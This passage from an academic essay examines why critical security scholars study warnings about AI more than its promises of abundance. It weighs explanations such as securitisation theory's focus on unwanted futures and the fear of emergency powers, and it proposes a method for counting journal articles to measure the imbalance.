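Of the six works from the field, two study mainly dangers, one studies mainly promises and three study both, which is a reasonable balance. But the promises they study are nearly all about winning wars or keeping countries safe. Schwarz and Csernatoni mention the forecasts of abundance. But none of the six works examines the claim that AI will end most disease or make everyone rich, even though governments have used such claims to justify spending and deregulation.

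### Why study threats first?

One explanation is that the field defines its subject as unwanted futures. *Translations of Security*, a 2022 book by Trine Villumsen Berling, Ole Wæver and two colleagues, is subtitled *A Framework for the Study of Unwanted Futures*. Wæver's theory of securitisation also starts from a threat. A promise of abundance describes a wanted future, so it seems to be a subject for other fields. Research on algorithms shows a similar pattern. Braun and Zanotti, citing a 2025 review by Madeleine Böhm, report that scholars of international political sociology, a neighbouring field, write mainly about "security, surveillance, migration and risk", a list that leaves out hospitals, laboratories and factories.

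The definition explains the gap more than it justifies it, because promises about AI usually also describe a future to avoid. Andreessen's manifesto has all the parts of a securitising speech. The lives AI would save are the valued object, regulation is the threat to them, and rejecting the precautionary principle is the exceptional measure. The White House adds the fear of losing to China. Scholars could analyse both without changing the theory.

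Fear of emergency powers is a better reason for checking warnings first. Many of these scholars began by studying detention without trial and mass surveillance. Their order makes sense if a false warning can put an innocent person in prison while a false promise mostly loses money. It also makes sense to watch promises that would give the state weapons, as Schwarz does.

However, this reason depends on how likely the bad outcome is, as well as how bad it would be. By December 2026 the warnings about AI had led mainly to reports, tests and advisory bodies. They might still lead to the planetary surveillance that Hobson and Corry fear, but a scholar who concentrates on that possibility without asking how likely it is reasons much as Cheney did. People can also be hurt without emergency powers, for example when a government drops a rule that protected a worker and she then loses her job to faulty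 software.

Some scholars may also go easier on utopias because they have utopian hopes themselves. Biegon and colleagues describe critical theorists who want to reclaim utopian thinking as a source of hopeful change, and who associate apocalyptic thinking with fear and anxiety. There is nothing wrong with that hope, but a scholar who holds it can't object to Andreessen merely for being utopian. The scholar has to challenge his evidence, or question who gets to choose the future he describes.

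### Can security scholars leave the promises to others?

Scholars of science and technology have studied promises for decades, so a security scholar could reasonably leave the subject to them. Belsunces Gonçalves, for example, examined deep hype, and *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) discusses Altman's statement that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". It treats the statement as a moral claim that presents a company as acting for all humanity, and denies that it is a prediction. The moral reading is useful, but denying that the statement is a prediction holds Altman to too low a standard. His claim is about how people could live, and statisticians could one day compare it with figures for income, illness and lifespan.

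Dividing the study of promises and warnings between different scholars is defensible only if someone can combine the results. Scholars of promises usually ask how expectations bring in money and support, while scholars of warnings ask which emergency powers a threat makes acceptable. The answers have no common measure, so nobody can combine them the way an accountant subtracts debts from income. A minister who reads only the security literature may learn to fear surveillance, and one who reads only about hype may learn to fear a bubble, but neither will learn whether the promises or the warnings deserve more suspicion.

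This defence also relies on too sharp a division. Biegon and colleagues date security scholars' interest in sociotechnical imaginaries to the late 2010s, and the standard definition of the term refers to "desirable futures". So security scholars have already borrowed a concept made for studying promises.

Researchers outside security studies have also examined the power of warnings. Bareis and colleagues, who reviewed academic papers on existential risk, argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy in ways that will be hard to undo. They mention that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech in September 2023, but one speech is weak evidence of a lasting effect on policy.

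It would be easier to defend a division in which political scholars study how claims about the future persuade people and other experts test whether the claims are true. Biegon and colleagues explain that researchers on imaginaries generally avoid testing hypotheses about regular causes and effects, because the meaning of a shared picture depends on its context. These researchers ask how a policy became possible, and most of them answer by analysing speeches, strategies and reports. This is a sensible way to learn how a claim persuades people, but it can't show whether the claim is true, since a speech about a vaccine reads the same whether or not the vaccine works. Doctors, economists and AI evaluators are better placed to find out. Political scholars could leave the testing to them, as long as the scholars read the results and don't call a claim speculative out of habit.

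### How to count the literature

Nobody seems to have counted how often critical security scholars study AI's promises and how often they study its warnings. Biegon and colleagues' review is qualitative and groups research by its ideas and methods. The case for unevenness therefore rests on a reading of eight selected works, and a different selection might show a different balance.

Counting articles could settle most of the question. A team could collect every article on AI since 2015 from five or six journals, such as *Security Dialogue*, *International Political Sociology* and *Contemporary Security Policy*. Two readers would separately record whether each article studies a promise, a warning, both or neither, and whether any promise concerns weapons, medicine or wealth. They would also record whether the article asks who gains from the claim, who suffers if it is wrong, what would refute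 it and how good the evidence is. If they often disagreed, the team would have to define its categories more clearly and start again.

The count should measure how often articles study each kind of future separately from how critically they treat it. Suppose 150 articles studied warnings and 50 studied promises, and 60 percent of each group asked who gained. The field would then give warnings three times as much attention but question both at the same rate. If the true rates were 60 percent for articles on warnings and 40 percent for those on promises, the team would need about 100 articles of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. There might be too few articles on promises to do this, but that shortage would itself suggest that the field pays promises less attention.

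The totals would also need a baseline. If ministers who discuss AI and security talk about dangers three times as often as benefits, scholars who study their speeches will also write more about dangers, even without any bias of their own. The team could establish the baseline by applying its categories to the speeches and strategies that the articles analyse. If those contained mostly promises, as the White House's AI Action Plan does, scholars could not attribute their focus on warnings to their sources.
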